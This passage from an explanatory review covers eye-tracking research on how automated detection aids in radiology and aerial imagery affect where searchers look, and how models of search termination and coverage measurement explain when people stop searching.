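# How automated cues change where people look in an image and when they stop searching: the eye-tracking evidence

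## Searching an image with and without an automated aid

Visual search is the task of finding a target among non-targets: a tumour in a chest X-ray, a knife in a suitcase, a vehicle in an aerial photograph. Some searchers use an automated aid, software that examines the same image and shows them what it found, usually by marking each suspicious spot. Radiologists call the older versions computer-aided detection (CAD) and the newer ones AI decision support.

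When an automated aid marks a target correctly, the mark helps people find it. The effect on how they search the rest of the image is less obvious. Aids leave some targets unmarked, and a searcher who has come to rely on the marks may look less at the unmarked parts or stop searching sooner. Researchers can't distinguish these two changes by counting missed targets, but they often can by recording where people looked and for how long.

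### Why the eyes have to move

According to *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021), the sixth version of an influential model of search, we recognise only a few items in an image at a time, although we see something everywhere and have the impression of seeing it all. Recognition is harder away from the centre of gaze, where we see less fine detail and nearby objects interfere with each other. There, a letter that is easy to read on its own becomes illegible when other letters are close to it, an effect called crowding.

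People look over an image by pausing on one spot for a few tenths of a second (a fixation) and then jumping to another (a saccade), three or four times a second. They have to search this way to find small, faint targets. Observers must look straight at a nodule in a chest X-ray to detect it, as *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* points out, and even then they may fail to recognise it.

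How much a searcher takes in from one fixation depends on the functional visual field, also called the useful field of view. Hulleman, Lund and Skarratt (2019), in *Medium versus difficult visual search*, define it as the area around fixation in which a person can decide whether the target is there. Its size depends on the target. A searcher would notice a red spot on a mammogram from far away, but would have to fixate much closer to a low-contrast mass to detect it. In earlier simulations, Hulleman and a co-author varied only the size of the field. A field of up to 30 items worked best for telling tilted lines from upright ones, up to seven items for finding a T among Ls, and a single item for a hard task with near-identical arrangements of squares.

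A thorough search takes less time when the viewer can notice the target farther from the point of fixation. Suppose a hypothetical image fills 40 by 30 degrees of the viewer's vision (one degree is about a centimetre on a screen 57 centimetres away). If the viewer can notice the target up to 5 degrees from fixation, each fixation covers about 79 square degrees, so about 15 well-placed fixations would cover all 1,200 in four or five seconds. If the radius is only 2 degrees, the same image needs about 95 fixations, which take close to half a minute, and longer in practice because real fixations overlap.

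Treating the field as a neat circle is a simplification, though. In one experiment that Wolfe reports, people looking for a T among Ls had a field with a radius of 5 to 8 degrees. Yet when the T lay within 2 degrees of where they were looking, their eyes went to it within the next three fixations only about 70% of the time. *Individual differences in crowding predict visual search performance* (2021) also takes time into account. It treats the field as the area in which a person can pick out the target within a given time, so a longer pause can make up for taking in information more slowly. *Hold it there! Dynamic adjustment of fixation duration in visual search tasks* (2026) found that most search fixations lasted less than 200 milliseconds, while many models assume 250. Any figure for how much of an image someone searched therefore depends on a radius that the researcher chose.

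### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a searcher checks 100 invented images, of which 10 contain a target, and answers "present" or "absent" each time.

| | Searcher answers "present" | Searcher answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the image (10) | 7 hits | 3 misses |
| No target in the image (90) | 9 false alarms | 81 correct rejections |

Target prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, is 10%. The hit rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Medical studies call this sensitivity, and they call the 81 out of 90 specificity. (Psychologists also use "sensitivity" for a different quantity, written d′, which measures how well a searcher separates targets from non-targets regardless of any leaning towards one answer.)

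That leaning is called the criterion, which is how much evidence the searcher needs before calling something a target. If the same person became more cautious, the counts might change to 5 hits, 5 misses and 3 false alarms. The person would miss two more targets despite looking in exactly the same places, so a rise in misses does not prove that anyone searched less.

Laboratory searches commonly put a target in half the images, whereas screening in North America finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). Misses are also hard to observe in a clinic, because the patient may leave and the researcher may never learn of the error. Experimenters therefore use images whose contents they know and make targets more common than they are in practice. This changes the task somewhat, because when targets are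 rare, people need more evidence to report one and are quicker to answer "absent".

### What an aid can report

An aid has hits, misses and false alarms of its own. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, laid out the combinations for 180 chest X-rays, using boxes as marks:

- a lesion with a box on it (96 images);
- a lesion with no box on it and no box anywhere else (12);
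- a lesion with no box on it and a false box elsewhere (12);
- no lesion and no box (48);
- no lesion and a false box (12).

The boxes therefore marked 96 of 120 lesions and left 48 of 60 lesion-free images unmarked, or 80% of each. The researchers simulated the aid instead of using working software. They took the correct boxes from the image collection's annotations, and a radiologist placed the false ones on things that people mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs. Simulation lets experimenters control exactly where the aid goes wrong. However, simulated aids may be easier to use than real ones, whose errors could fall on the images that people find hard.

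The searcher sees only an image with or without a box, not the five categories. How informative the absence of a box is differs across three situations.

The chance that an unmarked region contains the target depends on how reliable the marks elsewhere in the image are. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), participants looked for a T among Ls in 300 images, a third of which contained a T. A red circle sometimes surrounded one of the letters. For one group the circles were fairly reliable: by design, about 75 fell on the T, 25 fell on an L while a T was elsewhere, and 100 fell on an L in images with no T. A circled L therefore left a 20% chance (25 in 125) of a T somewhere else, down from 33% at the outset. For another group the circles were poor, and a circled L left a 43% chance (75 in 175). Finding that the mark was false was therefore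 a mild reason to stop in the first group and a reason to keep looking in the second. Participants were not told these rates and had to learn them during the task.

When an aid marks nothing in an image, no mark competes for the searcher's gaze, and the lack of marks gives the same weak reassurance about every part of the image. An aid can also state explicitly that the image contains no target. Both count here as no-target reports, but people may not treat them alike. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) compares the two. Its simulated aid displayed a verdict beside the mammogram and put no mark on the image itself. Out of 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer, the aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images. That left 10 cancers among the 190 unflagged images, so the chance of a cancer was about 5% in an unflagged image, compared with 10% overall. In two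 of the four experiments, participants saw no message with those 190 images. In the others, they read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The aid was equally accurate in all four experiments, so its accuracy cannot explain any difference in how people responded.

Commercial systems can combine these outputs. The aid that Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* marks suspicious regions in a mammogram, scores each one, and assigns the whole examination to a risk category. The Radiological Society of North America's press release on the study, *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), shows examinations in the "low risk" category, with no region scoring 40 or more. Such a label is a weaker form of a no-target report. Gommers said that low scores "likely reassured radiologists",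 a plausible interpretation of their behaviour.

When the output appears also matters. Patterson and Kunar note that in the older clinical routine, the radiologist reads the mammogram unaided, then switches on the marks and looks again. Marks that appear after a full search cannot impair that search, though expecting them might. A concurrent display shows the marks from the start.

### Two ways to miss the same truck

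An automated aid could change the search itself in two ways. The searcher may take as long as before but look more at marked places and less at the rest, or may stop sooner.

In a hypothetical search, an analyst must report every vehicle in an aerial image of a river valley. The image is divided into 12 equal sectors, and there is a truck under some trees in sector 11. Without an aid, the analyst spends two seconds on each sector and reports the truck. In a second version of the search, an aid places only one mark, a false one on a shed in sector 2, and leaves the truck unmarked.

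| Invented scan | Total time | Sectors looked at | Time on the truck's sector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 24 s | 12 | 2 s | Hit |
| With aid: gaze redistributed | 24 s | 8 | 0 s | Miss |
| With aid: search ends sooner | 16 s | 8 | 0 s | Miss |
| With aid: truck looked at but rejected | 24 s | 12 | 2 s | Miss |

If gaze is redistributed, the analyst studies the shed for ten seconds, gives seven other sectors the usual two seconds each, and uses up the normal search time before reaching sector 11. If the search ends sooner, the analyst spends no extra time on the shed, searches eight sectors at the usual pace, and then decides that the image is empty. Both cases produce the same miss after eight sectors, so neither the answers nor a map of coverage can distinguish them without timing data.

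Search time alone would not distinguish these cases either. In the last row, the analyst searches for the full 24 seconds, as in the redistributed scan, but looks at the truck and dismisses it. An aid could cause this by shifting the analyst's criterion, since the lack of a mark on an ambiguous shape is some reason to think it harmless. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, make this distinction between a search stage and a decision stage, and suspect that marks affect both.

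In real searches, people may both shift their gaze and stop early. An analyst might spend ten seconds on the shed and two on each of five other sectors, then stop after 20 seconds. Checking a mark can also lengthen the whole search while the unmarked area gets less time than it would without the aid. Researchers need searches of the same images without the aid for comparison. Timings are easiest to interpret when the image has no target, because finding a target is a reason to stop.

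There is some evidence that automated cues change where people look and some that they shorten searches. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists using AI fixated longer on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, with no detectable change in reading time. Moher and colleagues found that people given reliable circles as cues answered "absent" more quickly, but their experiment did not record gaze.

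### Who has studied this, and why they track eyes

Three groups of researchers have studied this problem. Vision laboratories mostly test students or online volunteers on artificial displays, in which they control the position of every target and mark. Radiology researchers test people who read medical images for a living, who are busy and scarce, so a study may have only three readers or a dozen. Specialists in military human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have studied searches of sensor and aerial imagery. Jeremy Wolfe's entry on visual search in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces applied work on searching for tumours in X-rays and mariners in the ocean back to the 1950s and early 1960s.

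The same vocabulary applies to different kinds of image, but the numbers may not carry over. A chest X-ray shows familiar anatomy from a standard angle, and a radiologist knows where nodules tend to be hidden, whereas an aerial image may show unfamiliar ground at any scale. Neither is divided into countable items like a display of letters, so *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (2019) favours the fixation over the item as the unit of analysis for X-rays and natural scenes.

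The usual device for recording fixations shines infrared light at the eye, films its reflection from the cornea, and works out the point of gaze from the position of that reflection relative to the pupil, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Researchers need such equipment because people do not know where they have looked. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, cite an experiment in which observers examined a scene for three seconds, then tried to mark their own fixations and did no better than when they were guessing.

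Researchers used eye tracking to study radiologists long before anyone used it to test an automated aid. In the 1970s, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they read chest films, to find out whether the readers had looked at the nodules they failed to report.

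## How searchers decide that nothing is there

A searcher can stop on finding the target, but one who has found nothing must decide at some point that further looking isn't worthwhile and answer "absent". To tell whether an aid shortens searches, we need some idea of what ends them without one. Psychologists have proposed several answers and tested them mostly on displays of letters, dots or lines, with hundreds of similar searches in a row.

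### Why people do not check everything

Searchers cannot reliably stop by checking every item, because they would have to remember which items they had already rejected, and this memory is poor. In 1998 Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe redrew all the items in new places every tenth of a second, so that nobody could keep track of the rejected ones, and people found targets just as efficiently as when the items stayed in place. In Guided Search 6, Wolfe assumes that searchers remember only about four to six rejected items. Earlier data had seemed to support exhaustive checking because, in many tasks, each extra item in the display adds about twice as much time to an "absent" answer as to a "present" one. This pattern would appear if people checked every item when there was no target and, on average, half of them when there was.

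"Absent" answers also come too early for searchers to have checked every item. In *Competitive guided search*, Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues (2013) compare real response times in a search for a digital 2 among 5s with those of simulated searchers who check every item before answering "absent", at about a tenth of a second per item. With 18 items, most of the simulated "absent" answers come later than the "present" ones, because checking all 18 takes longer than finding a target partway through. The real "absent" and "present" times overlap a great deal.

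Eye tracking shows that people can decide a target is absent without looking at every item. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022), students searched 24 small, dim Cs for one with its gap at the top. The gaps were so small that the students had to fixate a C to see where its gap was, but on average they fixated only 77% to 81% of the Cs before answering "absent".

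It isn't clear what searching "everything" in a photograph would mean. Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixing it up* that someone looking for a coffee mug at a picnic can conclude that it isn't there without checking every leaf on the trees. An analyst looking for trucks can likewise skip the middle of a river.

A time limit, at least in its simplest form, also fails to explain when people stop searching. In this model, a searcher stops when an internal timer runs out, and the timer runs a little fast in some searches and a little slow in others. In real data, many hits come later than the typical "absent" answer. The timer must have been running slow in those searches, or the person would have given up before finding the target. If the timer takes no account of how the search is going, it should run fast just as often, so there should be a miss for every late hit. Moran and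 colleagues, who take this argument from earlier work by Wolfe and others, note that people miss far fewer targets than that.

### A cutoff that moves after mistakes

Marvin Chun and Wolfe proposed in 1996 that people check only the items that look promising, and learn from their mistakes how promising an item has to look. In their model, a quick initial analysis of the whole display gives each item an activation, which is higher the more the item resembles the target. The searcher inspects items one by one, from the highest activation down, and answers "absent" once the remaining items all fall below a cutoff. If the cutoff excludes a quarter of the items, the searcher inspects six out of eight, or 12 out of 16.

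The cutoff rises a little after each correct "absent" answer, so fewer items qualify for inspection in the next search. After a miss it drops, and more items qualify. When searches are easy because the target stands out, the cutoff can rise far before the searcher misses a target, and "absent" answers become fast. When searches are hard, misses start sooner and keep the cutoff low.

Response times in the laboratory follow the saw-tooth pattern that this implies. "Absent" answers speed up gradually over a run of correct answers, then slow down sharply after a miss. However, Becker and colleagues stress that this adjustment depends on searchers finding out that they missed something. Laboratory software can tell them immediately. Outside the laboratory, a person who overlooks the scissors in a drawer concludes that they are somewhere else, and radiologists rarely learn of their misses.

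### A competition between looking and stopping

Moran and colleagues treat the decision to stop as a competition. Every item has a weight that reflects how much it stands out, and the chance that the searcher attends to it next is its share of the total weight. A "quit unit" competes alongside the items, and if it wins, the searcher answers "absent". The chance of this is:

quit weight ÷ (quit weight + combined weight of the items not yet rejected)

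The quit weight starts at zero, so the searcher never stops before looking at an item. Each time the searcher rejects an item, the quit weight grows by a fixed amount and that item's weight drops to zero. Both changes make stopping more likely.

Suppose a display has 12 equally conspicuous non-targets, each with a weight of 1, and the quit weight grows by 0.1 with each rejection. The chance of stopping is about 1% after one item, 9% after six (0.6 ÷ 6.6), 33% after ten and 100% after all 12. The searcher stops after 8.5 items on average and checks the whole display in about one search out of seven. With 24 items, the chance of stopping after six would be only 3%, so searches automatically last longer in larger displays.

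A conspicuous target that the searcher has not yet reached also adds to the total weight, which makes stopping less likely. The decision to stop therefore depends partly on what is still in the display, which avoids the problem with the timer. When a target would almost certainly have attracted attention first, as a red bar among green ones would, the quit weight can grow so much after the searcher rejects one item that the search ends.

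The model fits laboratory data closely. Moran and colleagues applied it to more than 100,000 searches by 28 people in three tasks. Its predicted response times were off by between 5 and 35 milliseconds on average, depending on the task, and its predicted error rates by at most 1.4 percentage points. In one task, the best fit implied that people identify an item in about 25 milliseconds, which is implausibly fast, so the researchers imposed a minimum of 50. The model also assumes that people remember every item they have rejected. The researchers estimate the growth of the quit weight separately for each task, so the model describes how people stop once they have a suitable setting, but not how they arrive at it.

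### The update rule in Guided Search 6

Guided Search 6 explains how the setting could change with experience. In Wolfe's simulation, the searcher starts examining a new item every 50 milliseconds, can examine up to five at once, and takes about 200 milliseconds to identify each one. After the searcher identifies the first item, a separate signal starts to rise, with random fluctuations, towards a quitting threshold. If the signal reaches the threshold before the searcher has accepted any item as the target, the searcher answers "absent". The threshold is proportional to the number of items, so it is twice as high for 20 items as for 10.

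With this signal, the simulation produced about 8% misses, as intended, and response times whose distributions resemble real ones. It did so even though the signal is close to being a timer again and might seem open to the same objection. However, the simulation exaggerated how much more each extra item slows "absent" answers than "present" ones. The ratio was about three, whereas in real data it usually lies between two and three.

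The threshold changes after each "absent" answer:

- after a correct "absent", it falls by one step;
- after a miss, it rises by 1 ÷ (2 × error goal × prevalence) steps.

The error goal is the share of targets the searcher is willing to miss. If the goal is 8% and half the images contain targets, each miss raises the threshold by 12.5 steps, offsetting 12.5 correct "absent" answers. If only 10% of images contain targets, each miss raises it by 62.5 steps.

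We can derive from this published rule where the threshold settles, if we ignore false alarms. Call the prevalence p, the error goal e and the miss rate m. Among a large number of images, a share 1 − p contain no target, and each of these lowers the threshold by one step. A share p × m contain a target that the searcher misses, and each of these raises it by 1 ÷ (2ep). The threshold stops drifting when the falls and rises are equal:

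1 − p = (p × m) ÷ (2 × e × p) = m ÷ (2 × e)

and therefore

miss rate = 2 × error goal × (1 − prevalence)

For 1,000 images and a goal of 8%, this gives:

| Prevalence | Correct "absent" answers | Steps up per miss | Misses that balance them | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 12.5 | 40 of 500 targets | 8% |
| 10% | 900 | 62.5 | 14.4 of 100 targets | 14.4% |
| 1% | 990 | 625 | 1.6 of 10 targets | 15.8% |

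So a searcher who follows the same rule with the same goal will miss nearly twice the share of targets when targets are rare. The miss rate can't go above twice the goal, because under this rule each miss raises the threshold more as targets become rarer. If a miss always raised the threshold by 12.5 steps, the same calculation would give a miss rate of 72% at 10% prevalence.

These are long-run averages. At 1% prevalence, the searcher would miss a target only about once in 630 images. The threshold would keep falling between misses, so the searches just before a miss would be much more hurried than the ones just after it.

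### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among pictures of overlapping objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The 30% miss rate is about double what the balance formula gives for a goal of 7%, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size.

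Hurried searches are only part of the explanation, because Guided Search 6 adjusts the searcher's criterion for calling something a target as well as how soon the search ends. Each hit makes the simulated searcher slightly more willing to say "present", and each false alarm makes it less willing, by a step 16 times as large. When targets are rare, there are few hits to offset the false alarms, so the criterion becomes strict and a searcher may look straight at a target and reject it. When Wolfe ran the simulation at five prevalences between 10% and 90%, it reproduced the quicker "absent" answers and stricter criterion at low prevalence, while the ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. With either adjustment switched off, it no longer reproduced this pattern.

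Gaze recordings can separate early stopping from a strict criterion. In a 2016 study, Chad Peltier and Mark Becker tracked people's eyes at different target prevalences and found signs of both. When targets were rare, people fixated fewer items before answering "absent", so they more often failed to fixate the target at all. The time they spent on the items they did fixate suggested that they also started out leaning towards "not a target".

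Expectation alone had the same effect on search time when radiologists read chest X-rays. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, reanalysed two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists. Every set of 30 X-rays contained 15 abnormal ones, but the researchers sometimes told the radiologists that there were 9 or 22. The times below are for the normal X-rays only.

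| Abnormal X-rays the radiologists expected | Average time per normal X-ray (two studies) | Share of the X-ray searched, by Fanshawe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 (30%) | 10.3 s and 8.5 s | 56% and 45% |
| 15 of 30 (50%) | 14.9 s and 14.5 s | 81% and 77% |
| 22 of 30 (73%) | 17.1 s and 18.3 s | 93% and 97% |

The radiologists spent roughly twice as long on a normal X-ray when a number in the instructions led them to expect that most of the set would be abnormal. If the threshold for ending a search moved only in response to right and wrong answers, that number could not have changed it, so something else must be able to set it.

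### Stopping once a target has become unlikely

Fanshawe's explanation is that searchers stop when they think it sufficiently unlikely that a target remains. Each part of the image that turns out to be empty lowers the probability that the image contains a target at all. If p is the probability at the outset and c is the share of possible locations searched so far, then the probability that there is a target in the rest is:

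p × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p × c)

This assumes that the searcher never misses a target in a place already searched, and that the target is equally likely to be anywhere. If some places are more likely than others and the searcher starts with those, the formula still works, with c as the probability that a target, if present, is in the area already searched.

Suppose that the searcher stops when the probability that a target is present falls below 5%. If that probability starts at 10%, the searcher has to check 53% of the locations. This rises to 95% of the locations if it starts at 50%, and 99.4% if it starts at 90%. The hypothetical analyst with 12 sectors of a river valley to search would therefore stop after seven sectors if one image in ten contains a truck, but search all 12 if half of them do. By the same logic, an aid's no-target report lowers the starting probability if the searcher believes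 it, so less searching seems worthwhile.

As a search continues without finding a target, the probability that there is one falls slowly at first and faster towards the end. A searcher who starts out 99% sure that there is a target, and has found nothing in 99% of the image, should still expect about a 50% chance of finding one in the last 1%.

To estimate how much of each X-ray the radiologists had searched, Fanshawe assumed that they searched at a steady rate and always stopped at the same probability. Their times fit a stopping point of just under 20%. The shares in the table are therefore inferred from search times, and nobody checked them against gaze recordings. We can test the idea further by calculating the stopping point from the times at 30% and 50% prevalence and using it to predict the time at 73%. The prediction for one study is 17.1 seconds, which matches the actual time. For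 the other, it is a little over 17 seconds, while the radiologists took 18.3. These are good predictions for such a simple formula, but two studies with three prevalences each cannot rule out other explanations.

In practice, people overlook some targets that they have looked at, so even a complete search leaves some doubt. If a searcher fails to recognise 30% of targets, never raises a false alarm, and starts with a 10% probability that a target is present, finding nothing in the whole image lowers that probability to about 3%. A second search of the same image could lower it further, so searching twice would make sense if the stopping point were strict enough.

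To use such a rule, a searcher needs some idea of how easily they would have noticed the target. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that every judgement of absence relies on the searcher's belief that they would have found the target by now if it were there. This belief concerns the searcher's own eyes and attention as well as the image. That would help explain why people search physically identical displays more or less efficiently depending on their target, a difference that Horstmann, Herwig and Becker (2016) investigated in *Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance*. Mazor regards the thresholds and quit units in the other models as ways of expressing the same belief, so he sees those models more as versions of his account than as rivals to it.

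### When nobody reports the misses

Becker and colleagues withheld feedback to test whether people can set their quitting threshold by how long it usually takes to find a target. Targets that people find quickly usually look different from those they find slowly, and this difference could itself change how people search, so the researchers inserted the target during the search. Every display started with 24 non-target Cs. After two seconds in one block of searches, or four seconds in another, the computer waited for the student's next eye movement and put a target where the eyes were about to land. People see very little while their eyes are moving, and the students did not notice the switch.

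When the targets arrived two seconds later, the students also took longer to answer "absent", but only by 0.65 seconds on average. In a repeat with targets in 80% of the searches instead of 50%, the delay was 1.08 seconds. The students also fixated more of the Cs before giving up, 80.4% against 77.6% in the original (a difference that just missed statistical significance) and 80.9% against 77.0% in the repeat. The time they spent on each C hardly changed in the original and rose by 13 milliseconds in the repeat. So the students who found targets quickly mostly stopped searching sooner rather than spending less time on each C.

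So quitting times adapt even when searchers get no feedback about misses, which the Chun and Wolfe rule cannot explain. The result also suggests that an aid could shorten searches even when it has marked nothing, since people used to finding marked targets quickly may come to expect quick finds.

The students adapted crudely, however. In another experiment, targets arrived after three seconds on average, with very little variation for one group and a lot for the other. Searchers should wait longer before giving up when arrival times vary more, but the two groups gave up equally late. In the two-second block of the repeat, the average "absent" search took students 5.8 seconds longer than finding a target, although targets nearly always appeared within a narrow window. The students also did not search longer when targets were more common. "Absent" answers took 9.4 and 10.3 seconds at 50% prevalence,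 and 9.1 and 10.0 seconds at 80%. These were different groups of students, so the comparison is weak, but it does not support the idea that the threshold rises with prevalence when there is no feedback.

Becker and colleagues made the task very difficult and gave people almost nothing to guide their eyes. They acknowledge that the effect may be smaller in scenes, where people have a better idea of where to look.

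### The first search of its kind

An adaptive threshold needs a starting value. In *Efficient search termination without task experience*, Mazor and Fleming investigated where this value comes from by testing many people on very few searches each. In their first experiment, 1,187 people each did 12 online searches for a red dot. The other items were either all blue dots or a mixture of blue dots and red squares. The first four displays contained no red dot, but the participants did not know this.

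When all the items were blue dots, people answered "absent" as quickly for eight items as for four. Each extra item added 0.15 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. When red squares were mixed in, each extra item added 18 milliseconds. People therefore knew, before they had seen any red dots in the experiment, that one would stand out among blue dots and be harder to spot among red squares. They then completed four searches with a red dot present, but their "absent" answers to the blue displays were no more efficient afterwards. Their practice before the experiment, searching for rotated Ts among Ls, could not have taught them anything about colour.

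Trial-by-trial adjustment can't account for this, because there had been nothing to adjust to. That does not refute Guided Search 6, since Wolfe says the update rule describes laboratory experiments with hundreds of similar searches. For a one-off search, such as looking in the refrigerator for last night's leftovers, he assumes people set an initial threshold from long experience of similar searches and a quick look at how much there is to go through. Everyone has long experience of seeing red things among blue things, so the experiment did not test whether people start with an equally good threshold for a type of image they have rarely seen.

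### Switching between easy and hard searches

If a person uses a single quitting threshold while switching at random between easy and hard searches, each miss in a hard search will slow the easy ones that follow, and each run of easy successes will make the next hard search too hasty. Wolfe and colleagues tested this by giving people four search tasks, first in separate blocks and then shuffled together. In one experiment, everybody looked for a green O, but the surrounding items made this trivial in one task and very hard in another. Miss rates ranged from about 3% to over 30%.

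Shuffling the tasks made little difference. People were slightly slower at some of the easy tasks and slightly faster at some of the hard ones, with no systematic change in errors. Their "absent" answers did not become much faster on hard displays or much slower on easy ones. Participants had done the blocked version first, so they might have learned a suitable threshold for each task and kept it. But a new group that did only the shuffled version had similar response times.

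Wolfe and colleagues also looked for the slowing after a miss that adaptive models predict. Everyone received feedback after each answer, which favoured finding it. In the separate blocks, the next correct "absent" answer after a miss tended to be slower than before the miss. This was reasonably clear in two of the first three experiments and hardly visible in the other. In the shuffled searches the slowing was weak or missing. The group that did only shuffled searches showed a hint of task-specific slowing. Their "absent" answers were slower after a miss in the same task, even though the next such answer came about ten searches later, but the effect was barely significant.

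These results are a problem for any model with a single threshold that rises and falls. People might keep a separate threshold for each task, or they might work out afresh when to stop for each display. The second possibility fits Mazor and Fleming's findings better, but the experiments leave both open. Shuffling did little harm, which is reassuring for anyone hoping to apply laboratory results to people whose images keep changing, such as an analyst who goes from a harbour to a forest. However, the laboratory displays were far simpler than images of harbours or forests.

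### Searching for longer than necessary

The models described so far explain why people stop before checking everything, but people also keep searching when there is nothing to gain. Amelia Hunt and colleagues had participants look for a line tilted 45 degrees to the right in a grid of 352 positions, sometimes with unlimited time and sometimes for only a fifth of a second. If accuracy hardly drops when people get only a glimpse, a long search adds little, and they should give up quickly when time is unlimited. The researchers found no relationship between the drop in accuracy and the length of the unlimited searches. They concluded that response times are generally longer than necessary, and that much of the variation is unrelated to how visible the target is. Their work appears only as a short conference summary without figures, in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2023 Meeting* (Lovell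 and Sharman, 2024).

Mazor describes how a back-to-front N stands out immediately among ordinary Ns, so people find it quickly however many Ns there are. When it is missing, they check the letters one by one. Mazor suggests they do this because they do not know how easily they would notice it. If so, people who overestimate how well a target would stand out should stop searching too soon.

The effort needed to answer also matters. *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, another conference summary, describes an experiment in which people had to press three keys for one answer and one key for the other. When "absent" required three keys, people took longer to give that answer and missed fewer targets. Pressing extra keys takes time but would not reduce misses, so people probably either searched for longer or became more willing to say "present".

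*Contributions of distractor dwelling, skipping, and revisiting to age differences* (2025), an eye-tracking study of Dutch adults aged 19 to 85, separated three possible influences on how long a difficult search takes: how long people look at each non-target, how many they skip, and how often they return to ones already seen. Long looks and return visits strongly affected search times at every age, whereas skipping made little difference. Two people can therefore take very different amounts of time to answer "absent" after looking at much the same share of the display.

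## Measuring how much of an image was searched

Researchers use gaze recordings to estimate how much of an image someone looked at, since search time alone does not show this. They calculate search coverage, the share of the image that fell within a chosen radius of at least one fixation. People can still overlook a target in an area that counts as covered.

### From gaze samples to fixations

An eye tracker records a stream of gaze positions, which software sorts into fixations and saccades. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) recorded 17 people, most of them radiologists or trainees, as they searched 80 mammograms for masses. Their tracker took 250 samples a second, so a quarter-second fixation produced about 60 samples.

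The tracker must be calibrated before the search. The viewer looks in turn at several points (nine in this study) at known positions on the screen. The software uses these recordings to map each arrangement of the viewer's pupil and corneal reflection to a screen position.

The software usually separates fixations from saccades by speed. In the mammogram study, a movement counted as a saccade if its peak speed reached 40 degrees per second, and a pause counted as a fixation if it lasted at least 50 milliseconds. Brunyé and colleagues give a minimum of about 100 milliseconds as an example. A 70-millisecond pause could therefore count toward coverage in one study but not in another.

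### From fixations to coverage

The researcher draws a circle of the chosen radius around each fixation, and then calculates:

coverage = area inside at least one circle ÷ area of the image

The circles around fixations often overlap, and the shared area counts only once. A program can mark every pixel within the radius of any fixation and divide the number of marked pixels by the total number in the image.

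Suppose an image measures 20 by 15 degrees, or 300 square degrees, and the viewer makes three fixations. All three are halfway down the image, at 5, 7.5 and 15 degrees from the left edge. With a radius of 2.5 degrees, each circle has an area of 19.6 square degrees, and the three add up to 58.9. The two circles on the left share 7.7 square degrees, so the viewer has covered 51.2, which is 17% of the image. Other radii give very different answers for the same three fixations:

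| Radius | Diameter | Sum of the three circles | Overlap | Area covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05° | 2.1° | 10.4 | 0 | 10.4 | 3% |
| 2.5° | 5° | 58.9 | 7.7 | 51.2 | 17% |
| 5° | 10° | 235.6 | 65.1 | 170.5 | 57% |

### Choosing the radius

Published studies have used circles 2.1 and 5 degrees in diameter. In the example, switching from the smaller circle to the larger raises coverage about fivefold. In one experiment on automated marks, the choice of circle size changed the result.

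Early studies of chest X-rays, summarised in *The Functional Visual Field(s) in simple visual search* (Wu and Wolfe, 2022), give the larger circles some support. In one, radiologists detected faint lung nodules best within 3.5 degrees of fixation. In another, radiologists saw each X-ray for only 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and detected half as many nodules when these were 5 degrees from where they were looking.

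*Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, a study of people searching CT scans of the lungs, reports that researchers working with flat medical images have treated the functional visual field, the area a person takes in from each fixation, as a circle 5 degrees in diameter. The study used 2.5 degrees because the field shrinks as images become more complex and novices may take in less from each fixation than experts. It was also unknown whether the added depth of a CT scan changes the size of the field. Halving the diameter reduces the area of each circle to a quarter.

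The circle counted as searched around each fixation should be smaller for a faint target than for a bold one. Lago, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of the useful field of view for single slices*, had people keep their eyes on one point while an image appeared for 0.2 to 1 second, with a target at varying distances from that point. They defined the edge of the useful field of view as the distance at which detection fell to a set level. This distance was 9 to 12 degrees for targets in CT images of the liver, but only 2.5 to 5 degrees for clusters of calcifications in breast images. A circle with a radius of 12 degrees has 23 times the area of one with a radius of 2.5 degrees.

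The result also varied with the difficulty of the cases and the viewer's expertise. Lago and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing a viewer's detection at each distance with their detection at the centre of gaze.

So the same gaze recording can show a thorough search for one target and a cursory search for another. An analyst might cover an aerial image well enough to rule out a ship on open water but not a truck under trees. Researchers can't get the right radius for either target from measurements on lungs and breasts, and would have to measure it with ships and trucks on similar backgrounds.

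### Three functional visual fields

Even for one target in one image, the functional visual field can mean three things, which Wolfe distinguishes in Guided Search 6:

- **Resolution field:** the area in which a person could identify the target without moving their eyes, if they knew where to direct their attention.
- **Attentional field:** the area in which a person might attend to items during the current fixation.
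- **Exploratory field:** the area to which the eyes might move next.

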